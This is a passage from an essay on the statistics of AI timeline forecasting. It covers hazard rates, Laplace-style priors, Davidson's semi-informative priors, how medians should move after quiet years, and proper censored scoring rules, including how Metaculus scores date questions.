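Many hazards change with time. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions*, a 2021 paper on the statistics of failure, uses "positive ageing" to mean that a component's remaining lifetime shrinks as it gets older, and "negative ageing" to mean that it grows. The hazard of death rises in old age, while a new machine's hazard of failure may fall because machines with serious defects tend to break early.

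In AI, the hazard may be rising because researchers build on earlier work and use far more computing power than they once did. It may instead be falling if people tried the easiest routes to transformative AI first.

How a forecaster spreads the hazard across the years affects how much the early quiet years count. Suppose three forecasters each give a yearly hazard that averages 10% over ten years. The first gives 10% every year. The second starts at 1% and adds two percentage points a year, reaching 19% in the tenth year. The third starts at 19% and falls to 1%.

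| Hazard | Chance of five quiet years | Ratio in favour of a 2% sceptic after five years | Ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 1% to 19% | 0.77 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Constant at 10% | 0.59 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Falling from 19% to 1% | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Ten years without the event count against all three forecasters about equally. After five, the forecaster with the rising hazard has hardly been tested, because she expected those years to be quiet. She can fairly use this defence only if she stated the rising hazard at the start. Otherwise, any forecaster could explain away a quiet decade by claiming to have expected the danger later.

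A year without the event also makes the median date later, by an amount that depends on the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the median moves by exactly one year. If the hazard is rising, the median moves by less than a year, so the expected wait gets shorter even though the predicted date is later. If the hazard is falling, the median moves by more than a year and the expected wait gets longer.

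### The letter in the desk

A hazard can rise even as the event becomes less likely ever to happen. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this with a puzzle about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing.

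Let *L* be the original chance that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *i* the number already searched. The chance that the letter is in one of the unopened drawers is *L*(*n* − *i*)/*n*, and the chance that the search has failed so far is 1 − *Li*/*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives the long-run hope, the updated chance that the letter is in the desk:

*L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *Li*)

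The short-run hope, the chance that it is in the very next drawer, is this figure divided by the number of unopened drawers:

*L* / (*n* − *Li*)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

An easier way to get the same numbers is to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. After seven empty drawers, three places remain, and only one of them is a drawer. The chance that the object is in that drawer, and so in the desk at all, is one in three.

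If each drawer stands for a year, a forecaster who has never changed her forecast could say that the event is more likely to happen this year than it has ever been, but less likely than ever to happen at all.

Falk and colleagues gave versions of this puzzle, and of an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 undergraduates and high-school students. Each student answered one question about the long run and one about the short run. Thirty-five saw that the long-run hope falls, and 27 saw that the short-run hope rises, but only 12 saw both. None of the students who had to give numerical answers got all three right.

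Two-thirds of the answers came from holding one probability fixed. Some students kept the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each unopened drawer at 10%, so their probability for the desk fell to 70% after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven. The right answers were 78%, 67% and 33%. Some students had apparently learned from coin tosses that past results never matter, and wrongly applied this to the drawers.

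People can make both mistakes about AI. An enthusiast whose long-run confidence never changes makes the first, like the students who kept the desk at 80%. A sceptic makes the second by subtracting the probability of each quiet year without raising the chances of the remaining years, which overstates how much the forecast probability should fall.

Teaching helped only a little. Of 54 new students, 18 solved a version of the puzzle about a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. None of those 18 then solved the bus puzzle, which has the same structure. Readers of AI forecasts probably wouldn't do much better without help.

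The short-run hope rises only because each empty drawer leaves one fewer to search. Falk and colleagues show that both hopes fall if the searcher forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try is 7.6%, down from 10%.

The original puzzle suits a forecaster with a deadline in mind. She might think that AGI, if it is possible at all, needs no more computing power than companies will have by 2035. Each quiet year then rules out one of a limited number of dates. The professor's search suits someone who thinks AGI may be impossible and has no idea when it would arrive if it is possible. For that person, a quiet year should lower both the chance that AGI comes in the next year and the chance that it ever comes.

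### When nobody knows the hazard

Most of us are unsure of the hazard itself. Suppose you give equal weight to a hazard of 30% a year and one of 2%. Your estimate for the first year is the average, 16%. Ten years without the event are about 29 times as likely under the lower hazard, so the weight on the higher hazard falls from 50% to about 3%, and your estimate for the eleventh year is 2.9%. The true hazard is constant on either theory, so your estimate fell only because you learned which theory is more likely to be true.

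Ord proves more generally that if a constant hazard is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the estimated hazard approaches 1/*t* after a long period of *t* years without the event. The median wait also approaches *t* years, so something that has not happened for 50 years has about an even chance of not happening for another 50. This holds only if the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example above, the hazard could not be below 2%, so the estimate would never fall below 2%, however many quiet years passed.

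Years without the event are strong evidence against a high annual probability, but they do little to distinguish between low ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this point about AI in 2012, in a passage that the online edition of Falk and colleagues reprints. They imagined tossing a weighted coin for each of the 56 years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research is usually said to have begun. If the coin had a 10% chance of producing AI each year, the chance of 56 years without it would be 0.3%. At 1% a year, that chance would be 57%, and at one in a million it would be nearly 100%. The 56 years therefore barely help distinguish between AI in two hundred years and AI in two million.

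The oldest formula for this situation is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every possible yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* quiet years, it gives the next year a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The rule is convenient but has at least three serious faults:

- With *n* = 0, it gives the event a 50% chance in the very first year, and a 91% chance in the first ten. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, concludes that it typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.
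- The answer depends on how we divide up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.
- The chance that the event never happens is zero, however long the silence lasts. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss an alternative from 1932 that allows for "never".

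Sevilla and Erdil fix the second fault by shrinking the trials until time is continuous. After *T* quiet years, the chance of another *t* quiet years is then 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). If we count 70 quiet years from the Dartmouth conference to 2026, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/71, or 1.4%, and the chance that it takes at least another 70 years is 50%. They warn that their formula works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. For example, the formula would give a building that has stood for one month an even chance of coming down within another month.

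### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to fix Laplace's rule for use on AI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

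His rule needs two numbers besides the count of failures. One is the first-trial probability, 1/*N*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. He based his on how long other ambitious projects had taken, such as long-term goals in science and engineering and unsolved problems in mathematics. The other is the number of "virtual successes", *v*, which measures how sure we were of the first number. After *n* failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is

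1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200 with *v* = 1. With *v* = 10 it falls only to 1/110, because we began almost certain that 1/100 was right, and with *v* = 0.1 it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson thought the last two updates unreasonable and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) is a shorter guide to the method, with diagrams.

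When *v* = 1, the product of the yearly chances simplifies, and the chance that the next *k* years are also quiet is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). With his preferred *N* of 300, *n* = 64 quiet years up to 2020 and *k* = 16 years to 2036, this is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

| Chance in the first year | Chance for the next year after 64 quiet years | Factor by which silence lowered it | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
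|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 33 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 1.6 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 1.2 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.06 | 1.5% |

The more optimistic someone was in 1956 about building AGI soon, the more its absence since then should have changed their mind. Someone who began with a 1/1,000 chance per year has learned almost nothing from it. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far cannot justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. Anyone with a lower figure must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, and needs to defend that belief on other grounds.

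He also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, which is much like the letter not being in the desk. If that possibility starts at 20%, 64 years without AGI raise it to 23% if the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10.

These figures depend on what counts as a trial. Davidson used three definitions:

- One calendar year.
- A 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI.
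- A 1% increase in the most computing power (compute) that anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. The last two are higher mainly because he expected research and compute to grow quickly, which would mean many more trials before 2036. Part of the rise to 15% comes from starting the count later.

How much we should learn from a year without AGI depends on what we count as a trial. On the compute definition, a year contains about 139 trials if the compute behind the largest system quadruples, and none if it doesn't grow. Someone who thinks compute drives progress should therefore learn a lot from a year without AGI if compute grew rapidly, and nothing if it didn't grow, while someone who counts calendar years should learn the same amount either way. A forecaster who uses the compute definition to argue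 that AGI is near cannot fairly switch to calendar years when a decade of huge growth passes without it.

The starting date matters too. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if the count starts in 1956, but 12% if it starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. For the same reason, the absence of AGI in the 1970s is no evidence against a forecaster who only began predicting its imminent arrival in 2020.

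A probability can also fall simply because less time remains before the deadline. Davidson's overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8.0%, and it drops to 4.6% if we add the assumption that AGI has not arrived by 2025. Losing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could have met the deadline would reduce 8.0% to about 5.5% if every year were equally likely. Only the rest of the drop could reflect a belief that AGI is harder to build than previously thought.

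The method assumes a constant chance per trial, which is unrealistic. When Davidson instead assumed that researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance of AGI began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades, it was within a factor of two of the yearly chance in his simpler model, provided both models gave AGI the same chance of arriving in the first hundred years.

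A more important limitation is that he deliberately left out how capable AI systems already are. A person coming out of isolation in 2026 would learn far more from an afternoon with a current system than from hearing that AGI had not arrived. His estimates for 2036 are therefore a poor guide to what anyone should believe now. They do show how much AGI's absence should change a forecast by itself, which is fairly little for most starting assumptions.

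### Why a median should move when nothing happens

If a forecaster learns nothing in a year except that the event didn't happen, her median date should usually move later, because the probability she gave to that year now has to be spread over later ones. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay also by Ord, gives enough detail about one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts to show this. The forecast is for an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His modal year was 2028 and his median was 2030, about four years away. The essay divides his probability among US presidential terms, and the last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

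| Period | Original chance | Chance if there is no such system by January 2029 | Chance if there is none by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | | |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If nothing has happened by January 2029, his median should be just after January 2033, again about four years away. If nothing has happened by January 2033, it should be more than four years away. The original forecast already includes both delays, but the essay says that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining.

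A forecaster can rationally expect to lower her forecast after a quiet year, because she would raise it to 100% if the event happened instead. She should expect many small falls and possibly one large jump. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year. The chance that the event happens by a fixed date seven years away is 52%. After one quiet year, six years are left and the chance is 47%. But there was a 10% chance that the event would happen in that first year, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 47% + 0.1 × 100%, which equals the original 52%.

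The same holds for the average date. With a 10% annual hazard, the event comes on average in year 10. A quiet first year moves this average to year 11, while an event in the first year would have moved it to year 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average to year 10 (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10). Anyone who checks the forecast after a quiet year sees only the one-year delay, because the nine-year shift in the other direction happens only if the event occurs.

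Expected upward and downward revisions cancel exactly for an average but not always for a median, so the best check is on the probability that the event happens by a fixed date. This probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. A comment on the LessWrong post *Is Metaculus slow to update* gives a one-line proof and adds that the log-odds need not behave the same way. A predictable trend in a forecaster's log-odds therefore doesn't by itself show a mistake.

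Real forecasters also get news during years without the event, and this news can easily outweigh the event's absence. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, though some of these dates are reconstructed from other forecasts. The event's absence alone can never make a median earlier, so the change must have come from new evidence, new reasoning or a new definition of the event.

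Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Seven months without AGI can explain only a small part of this four-year delay. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay largely to corrections to its forecasting model and then to early results from a new one. Such a change deserves more scrutiny than a median that slips by a year each year, because it means the forecaster now thinks the earlier reasoning was wrong.

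Some drift does show that a forecaster is inconsistent. Suppose the person who says "50% within five years" every January always puts the whole 50% on the fifth year. In January 2015 she gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2019 and no chance of arriving sooner. Then 2015 passes without AI, as she was certain it would, so she has learned nothing. Yet in January 2016 she moves the 50% to 2020 and gives 2019 no chance. Her probability for AI by the end of 2019 has fallen from 50% to zero without any news.

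If a forecaster never gives the event any chance of happening in the next twelve months, a critic who checks only her January forecasts for the coming year will find a perfect record. To find the fault in her forecasts, the critic has to compare her 2015 forecast for 2019 with her 2016 forecast for 2019.

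## Scoring a forecast before the event has happened

The record on transformative AI is right-censored, meaning that it stops before the event and so gives only a lower limit on the event's date. Such records are common in medical research. If a patient is alive when a study ends, the researchers know that she lived at least that long, but not when she will die. Anyone scoring AI forecasts can use the methods that statisticians have developed for these studies.

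Two hypothetical forecasters illustrate these methods. S expects the event soon and gives it a 20% chance in each year, provided it has not already happened. L expects it later and gives it a 3% chance on the same terms. S's median date is in year 4 and L's is in year 23.

### Three shortcuts that fail

The simplest policy is to score nobody until the event happens, but then forecasts of an event that never happens would never get a score. The policy would also favour S, even with many events to score. Suppose 1,000 separate events each have a true hazard of 3% a year, as L says. After ten years, about 263 of them have happened, and S gets a better log score than L on every one, because she gave more probability than he did to each of the first ten years. A scorer who ignores the other 737 would wrongly conclude that S is the better forecaster.

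Another shortcut is to score the forecasts as if the event had happened today. After ten years without the event, S would lead, because she gave year ten a 2.7% chance and L gave it 2.3%. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) proves that a score that treats every record as ending in the event is not proper, because some false forecasts do better on average than the true one.

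People also measure how far a forecaster's median was from the actual date. After ten years without the event, S's median is at least seven years too early. We can't yet compare that with L's error, which will be twelve years if the event comes in year eleven, zero if it comes in year twenty-three, and larger the later it comes after that.

The distance from the median also ignores how a forecaster spread probability across the other years. Someone who was certain of year four has the same median as S. If the event comes in year six, both medians are off by two years, even though S gave that year 6.6% and the other forecaster gave it 0%. As Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, absolute error is a proper score for the median but not for the whole distribution.

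### The censored log score

The censored log score depends on whether the event has happened by the scoring date, *c*. Let *F*(*c*) be the forecaster's probability that the event happens by then, and *f*(*t*) their probability density at date *t*.

- If the event happened at date *t*, the score is ln *f*(*t*).
- If it has not happened yet, the score is ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), the log of the survival probability.

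Higher scores are better, as with the ordinary log score. For year-by-year forecasts, like those of S and L, the probability given to the year of the event replaces the density.

The survival probability is a product with one factor per year, so its log is a sum with one term per year. A quiet year adds ln 0.80 = −0.223 to S's total and ln 0.97 = −0.030 to L's, so S loses about 0.19 relative to L. The year the event happens adds ln 0.20 = −1.61 to S's total and ln 0.03 = −3.51 to L's, so S gains about 1.90 relative to L.

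| Year | S if still quiet at year's end | L if still quiet at year's end | S if the event comes this year | L if the event comes this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −1.61 | −3.51 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −0.15 | −2.50 | −3.63 |
| 10 | −2.23 | −0.30 | −3.62 | −3.78 |
| 11 | −2.45 | −0.34 | −3.84 | −3.81 |
| 20 | −4.46 | −0.61 | −5.85 | −4.09 |

L leads as long as the event hasn't happened. S overtakes him if it happens in year ten or earlier, because nine years without the event leave her only 1.73 behind him, but he stays ahead if it happens later.

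After ten quiet years, L leads by 1.93, which is the log of a likelihood ratio of 6.9 in his favour. The score therefore measures the same evidence as the likelihood ratios used earlier for quiet years, but it can also account for the event's arrival.

Even the final result is only modest evidence of who was right. If L's hazard is correct, there is a 26% chance that the event comes within ten years and S finishes ahead. If S's hazard is correct, there is an 11% chance that the event doesn't come in that time and L finishes ahead.

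When a score uses a density, only the differences between forecasters' scores matter. Measuring time in days instead of years divides every density by 365, which lowers everyone's score at the event by 5.9 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Why the score is proper

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, start from a simple idea: censor the forecast in the same way as the data, then score it as usual. Suppose we have decided to score S and L at the end of year five. We would do the following:

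1. Keep the probability that each forecaster gave to each of the first five years.
2. Merge everything later, including "never", into one outcome called "not by the end of year five".
3. Describe what actually happened in the same terms.
4. Take the log of the probability that each forecaster gave to that outcome.

| Outcome | S's probability | L's probability | S's log score | L's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
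| Year 1 | 20.0% | 3.0% | −1.61 | −3.51 |
| Year 2 | 16.0% | 2.9% | −1.83 | −3.54 |
| Year 3 | 12.8% | 2.8% | −2.06 | −3.57 |
| Year 4 | 10.2% | 2.7% | −2.28 | −3.60 |
| Year 5 | 8.2% | 2.7% | −2.50 | −3.63 |
| Not by the end of year 5 | 32.8% | 85.9% | −1.12 | −0.15 |

There are now six possible outcomes, and we will know which one has happened by the scoring date, so we can use the ordinary log score. This score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If L believes his own figures, he expects to score −0.63 by reporting them and −1.25 by reporting S's. If S believes hers, she expects to score −1.68 by reporting them and −2.44 by reporting his.

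Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove the same result for continuous time. They split the average loss from a wrong forecast into two parts:

- The error about whether the event happens by the scoring date.
- The error about when it happens, if it does happen by then.

Both parts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much worse a forecast scores on average than the true probabilities would. These divergences are never negative, so no forecast can score better on average than the true probabilities.

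If L is right, S is badly wrong about whether the event will happen within five years, but nearly right about how its chances are divided among those years. The true five-year chance is then 14.1%, and S said 67.2%. Her loss from that error is 0.141 ln(0.141/0.672) + 0.859 ln(0.859/0.328), or 0.607. Her total expected loss is 0.612, so her error in dividing the chances among the years adds only 0.005.

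### Censored versions of the Brier score and the CRPS

Jonkers and colleagues apply the same idea to other scores, including the Brier score, which needs a deadline. If the deadline falls before the scoring date, the censored Brier score is the same as the ordinary one. For example, if the deadline is the end of year five and the event has not happened by then, S gets 0.672² = 0.45 and L gets 0.141² = 0.02, where lower is better.

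If a question's deadline falls after the scoring date, everyone gets zero on that question, even if the event has already happened. This rule is necessary, even though it seems to waste information. Suppose the question is whether the event will happen by the end of year fifteen, and we score it at the end of year ten. The only answer we could have by then is yes, so if we scored the forecasts whenever we had an answer, a forecaster who said 100% could never lose.

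The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines the Brier scores for every possible deadline. At each date *s*, it takes the squared difference between *F*(*s*), the forecast probability that the event has happened by then, and the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. It then adds these up over all dates. For an event at date *t*, the result is

∫₀ᵗ *F*(*s*)² d*s* + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − *F*(*s*))² d*s*

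The first part penalises a forecaster for expecting the event too early, and the second for expecting it too late. Lower is better. The censored version stops at the scoring date *c*:

- If the event happened at date *t*, the score is ∫₀ᵗ *F*(*s*)² d*s* + ∫ₜᶜ (1 − *F*(*s*))² d*s*.
- If it has not happened yet, the score is ∫₀ᶜ *F*(*s*)² d*s*.

If we approximate the CRPS by adding up the Brier scores from the end of each year, S scores 4.6 after ten years without the event and L scores 0.3.

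Under the CRPS, the ranking of two forecasters can reverse after the event has happened. Suppose the event comes in year eight. At the end of year ten, S scores 2.4 and L scores 1.8, so L is ahead. At the end of year twelve, S still scores 2.4 but L scores 2.8, because he had given the event only a modest chance of happening by years eleven and twelve. A partisan scorer could pick whichever date suited them, so the date has to be fixed beforehand. The log score can't reverse the ranking after the event, so S takes the lead as soon as it happens and her lead never changes.

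Sometimes nobody knows in advance when a record will stop, as when patients can drop out of a medical study at any time. For these cases, Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the dates on which the record could have stopped, weighting each date by its probability. The censored log score doesn't need this adjustment, because it doesn't depend on how long the record would have lasted if the event had not ended it.

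### Disputes over which scores are proper

Statisticians have argued about several of these scores, often because of small differences in formulas or assumptions. An earlier censored CRPS, which its inventors described as proper, continued the second integral to infinity instead of stopping it at the scoring date. Rindt and colleagues showed that it is not proper. Under that formula, doubts about what happens after the scoring date can only worsen a forecaster's score and false confidence is not penalized, so the best strategy is to claim that the event is certain to have happened by the scoring date. In one of their examples, where lower scores are better, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one scored 1.6. The censored log score ranked the true distribution first.

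The usual censored Brier score for medical data gives extra weight to some of the remaining patients to make up for those who dropped out. Rindt and colleagues found that this score can favour a false forecast if some kinds of patient drop out more often than others and the weights ignore this. They attribute the problem to the difficulty of estimating the weights.

Zobolas and colleagues reply that the fault can remain even with exactly correct weights when the event may never happen and some records might never be cut off. Suppose there is truly a 70% chance that the event has not happened by a deadline and a 50% chance that it never happens. Suppose also that half the records would not be cut off by the deadline and 20% would never be cut off. By their formula, a forecaster would get the best expected Brier score by saying 62.5% instead of 70%. They prove that the censored log score can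 fail in a similar way, although it behaved well in their simulations.

This result doesn't rule out the log score for AI forecasts, even though transformative AI may never arrive. The calculation behind it leaves out every record in which neither the event nor the end of observation ever comes, and those records would count in favour of a forecaster who said "never". If we fix a scoring date and give every record with no event by then its log survival probability, we leave none of them out. In the five-year table above, "never" is part of the last row, so the log score remains proper.

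Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, makes the further objection that the proof by Rindt and colleagues relies on unstated assumptions. Most forecasts divide time into intervals, and a record may stop partway through one. To score such a record, the scorer has to know how likely the event was in the rest of the interval. Yanagisawa examines four scores, two of them new, that are proper if the scorer has the right weights for estimating this, but those weights depend on the true distribution, which nobody knows.

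Jonkers and colleagues tested calculating the weights from the forecast being scored. They simulated four patterns of censoring, each with one true forecast and four false ones. With these weights, the log score from Yanagisawa's paper ranked the true forecast second in three of the four patterns, and his Brier score ranked it last in one. Their own censored scores ranked the true forecast first every time. For yearly forecasts of AI, we can avoid the problem by scoring only at the end of a year, so that no interval is partly over.

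Medical researchers often use different measures that depend only on rankings, most commonly the concordance index, or C-index. This is the share of patient pairs in which the one who died first had the higher predicted risk. A model that predicts twice the true survival time for every patient still gets a perfect C-index, because it puts them in the right order. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 recent papers on survival analysis and found that about 72% used measures that didn't fit their stated aims, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring.

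For the same reason, we can't use the C-index to settle a dispute about how soon AI milestones will arrive. If S and L forecast several milestones in the same order, they get the same C-index, even if L's expected waits are seven times as long as S's. With only one event, there are no pairs to compare. Rindt and colleagues also constructed a false distribution that scored 0.75 on one version of the index, while the true distribution scored 0.54.

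The index has several versions, which need different kinds of prediction as input. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (2021) therefore warns against comparing one model's result on one version with another's on a different version.

### What a quiet record cannot test

The proofs above assume independent censoring, meaning that the date a record stops gives no further information about when the event would have happened. In medicine, researchers usually assume this only among patients who are alike on measured characteristics. Jonkers and colleagues, for example, forecast kidney injury in intensive-care patients, whose records ended when they died or left the unit. The sickest patients may be more likely to die soon and to develop kidney injury. The method works only if the measured data account for this.

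Fixing the scoring date in advance satisfies the assumption, but choosing it after seeing the news may violate it. For example, a critic of S might publish scorecards only when AI progress seems to have stalled. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the most extreme violation, because it would end the scoring.

Even a perfectly fair score tests only the part of a forecast that covers dates up to now. Suppose three forecasters all gave the event 3% a year for the first ten years, but disagreed about what comes next:

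- L keeps to 3% a year.
- Another forecaster thinks that if the event hasn't happened in ten years, it never will.
- A third is certain that it will happen in year eleven if it hasn't happened before.

After ten quiet years, all three score −0.30. L's good score is therefore not evidence for his forecast about year eleven. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medicine. If a study follows patients for two years, any estimate of their five-year risk relies on extrapolation.

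It may be reasonable to trust someone's forecasts for the 2030s because they forecast the 2020s well, but that is a judgement about the forecaster that goes beyond the score. The score covers only the years that have passed, so someone who predicts the event "soon" but not "now", for example by putting almost all of the probability on 2032, will have lost hardly anything by the end of 2030.

### Scoring revised forecasts

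Forecasters change their minds. If we score only their latest forecast, they can escape the penalty for earlier ones, but scoring only their first keeps penalising them for a view they have given up. It is fairer to score each year using the hazard from the forecast in force when that year began, then add up the yearly log scores.

Suppose that after five quiet years, S comes to agree with L and lowers her hazard to 3% a year. Here is how three methods would score her after another five quiet years.

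| Method | S's score after ten quiet years | L's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Use her first forecast throughout | −2.23 | 1.93 |
| Use her latest forecast throughout | −0.30 | 0 |
| Use the forecast in force each year | −1.27 | 0.96 |

With the chained score, L's lead stops growing when she changes her mind and adopts his forecast, but it stays at 0.96. To catch up, she has to make better forecasts than his from then on.

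Revising can also lower her score. If the event comes in year eight, her chained score is −4.68 and L's is −3.72. If she had kept to 20%, she would have scored −3.17 and beaten him.

Chaining also solves the problem of deadlines that are moved before they expire. Suppose that in January 2026 someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. In January 2029 she moves the deadline to the end of 2033, and in January 2032 to the end of 2036, each time keeping the 50%. No deadline has passed, so a list of her missed predictions would be empty. But if each 50% comes from a constant hazard of about 13% a year, chaining adds 0.14 to her penalty for every year without transformative AI. After nine such years, at the end of 2034, her penalty will be 1.25.

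If a forecaster never revises, the chained score equals the censored log score of her original forecast. The score is still proper if she does revise, because each year is a separate question about what happens next, and she gets the best expected score on each by reporting her true probability. The total for the years without the event, with the sign reversed, is called the accumulated hazard. It also provides a test of whether someone has said "soon" too often.

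A yearly chain does not penalize a forecaster for a quiet decade if, like the one described earlier, she always puts her whole 50% on the fifth year from now. Longer periods fix this. If we use the forecasts she made in January 2015 and January 2020, each for the next five years, she scores ln 0.5 twice, for a total of −1.39 by the end of 2024. She would have the same total if she had put the hazard at about 13% every year. The scorer should choose the periods beforehand and use the same ones for everybody.

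### How Metaculus scores date questions

Metaculus already uses a form of the censored log score. When it asks for the date of an event, forecasters give a probability distribution over a range of dates, and if the range has an open end, they can place some of their probability beyond it. If the event happens within the range, Metaculus uses the log of the density at that date. If the range ends before the event happens, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster placed beyond the end as it would score a forecast on a yes-or-no question about whether the event would come later.

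The end of the range therefore works as a scoring date. If a question covered ten years, S would put 10.7% probability beyond the end and L would put 73.7%. After ten years without the event, their log scores would be −2.23 and −0.30, as before.

One question of this kind asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. The range ended on March 29, 2022, and no booster had flown by then, so Metaculus resolved the question as later than that date. *Numerical question updates*, the site's announcement of open-ended ranges, explains that every result beyond the end gives the same points and "can be considered 'never.'" So two forecasters who placed the same total probability beyond the end got the same points, even if one expected a flight a month later and the other expected no flight at all.

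Metaculus converts the log score into a Baseline score, which compares the forecaster with someone who knows nothing. For a question with one open end, this ignorant forecaster places 5% beyond the range and spreads the other 95% evenly within it. If the event happens within the range, the Baseline score is

100 × (ln *f* − ln 0.95) / 2

where *f* is the forecaster's density, measured so that a flat forecast entirely within the range has a density of 1. If the event came in the third year of a ten-year range, S would get about +15 and L about −61. Metaculus also adds 0.01 to every density, which prevents extremely bad scores but makes almost no difference here.

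Yes-or-no questions with a deadline need extra care, because they can resolve early only as yes. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, using the forecast in effect at each moment. If the question resolves early, the forecaster gets zero for the remaining time, so even an excellent forecast may earn only a few points.

Metaculus justifies this with a hypothetical worker, Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing his job after a review this week. If he keeps it, he has a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. His honest forecast of losing his job by the end of the year is therefore 24% this week and 5% after that. But he could forecast 99% this week, because the question can only resolve early as yes, and then drop to 5%.

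| Strategy | Average score if only the time before resolution counts | Average score if the remaining time counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | +36 | +56 |
| 99% in the first week | +68 | +48 |

Without the zeros, exaggerating pays almost twice as well as honesty. With them, honesty pays better.

The zeros also make early successes look small. Suppose Metaculus asks S and L whether the event will happen within ten years. S says 89%, L says 26%, and the event happens at the end of year one. Their Baseline scores would be +84 and −93, but averaging over ten years shrinks them to about +8 and −9. S still wins, but someone who saw only her +8 might think she had barely beaten a coin toss.

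Censoring also affects studies of the site's record. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak and inconclusive evidence that the site's forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. A study that covers only resolved questions overrepresents events that came early, because a question about when an event will happen resolves before the end of its date range only if the event happens. This should make forecasters seem to have underestimated progress, so it can't explain the apparent overestimate. Todd's more recent comparison points the other way.

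## Records kept only when the event happens, or only when it does not

A study of resolved questions leaves out every forecast whose event is still to come. Public argument about forecasters is even more selective. Journalists look for the economists who predicted a financial crash after it happens, but hardly anyone checks who predicted an ordinary year. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

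Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) discuss both examples in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They explain that if people examine forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy and honest forecasters look incompetent.

### Why exaggeration wins

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q*, reports *r*, and gets a log score only if the event happens. Her expected score is *q* ln(*r*), which keeps rising until *r* reaches 100%, whatever *q* is. The term that normally penalizes exaggeration, (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*), is missing because nobody scores her forecast when the event does not happen.

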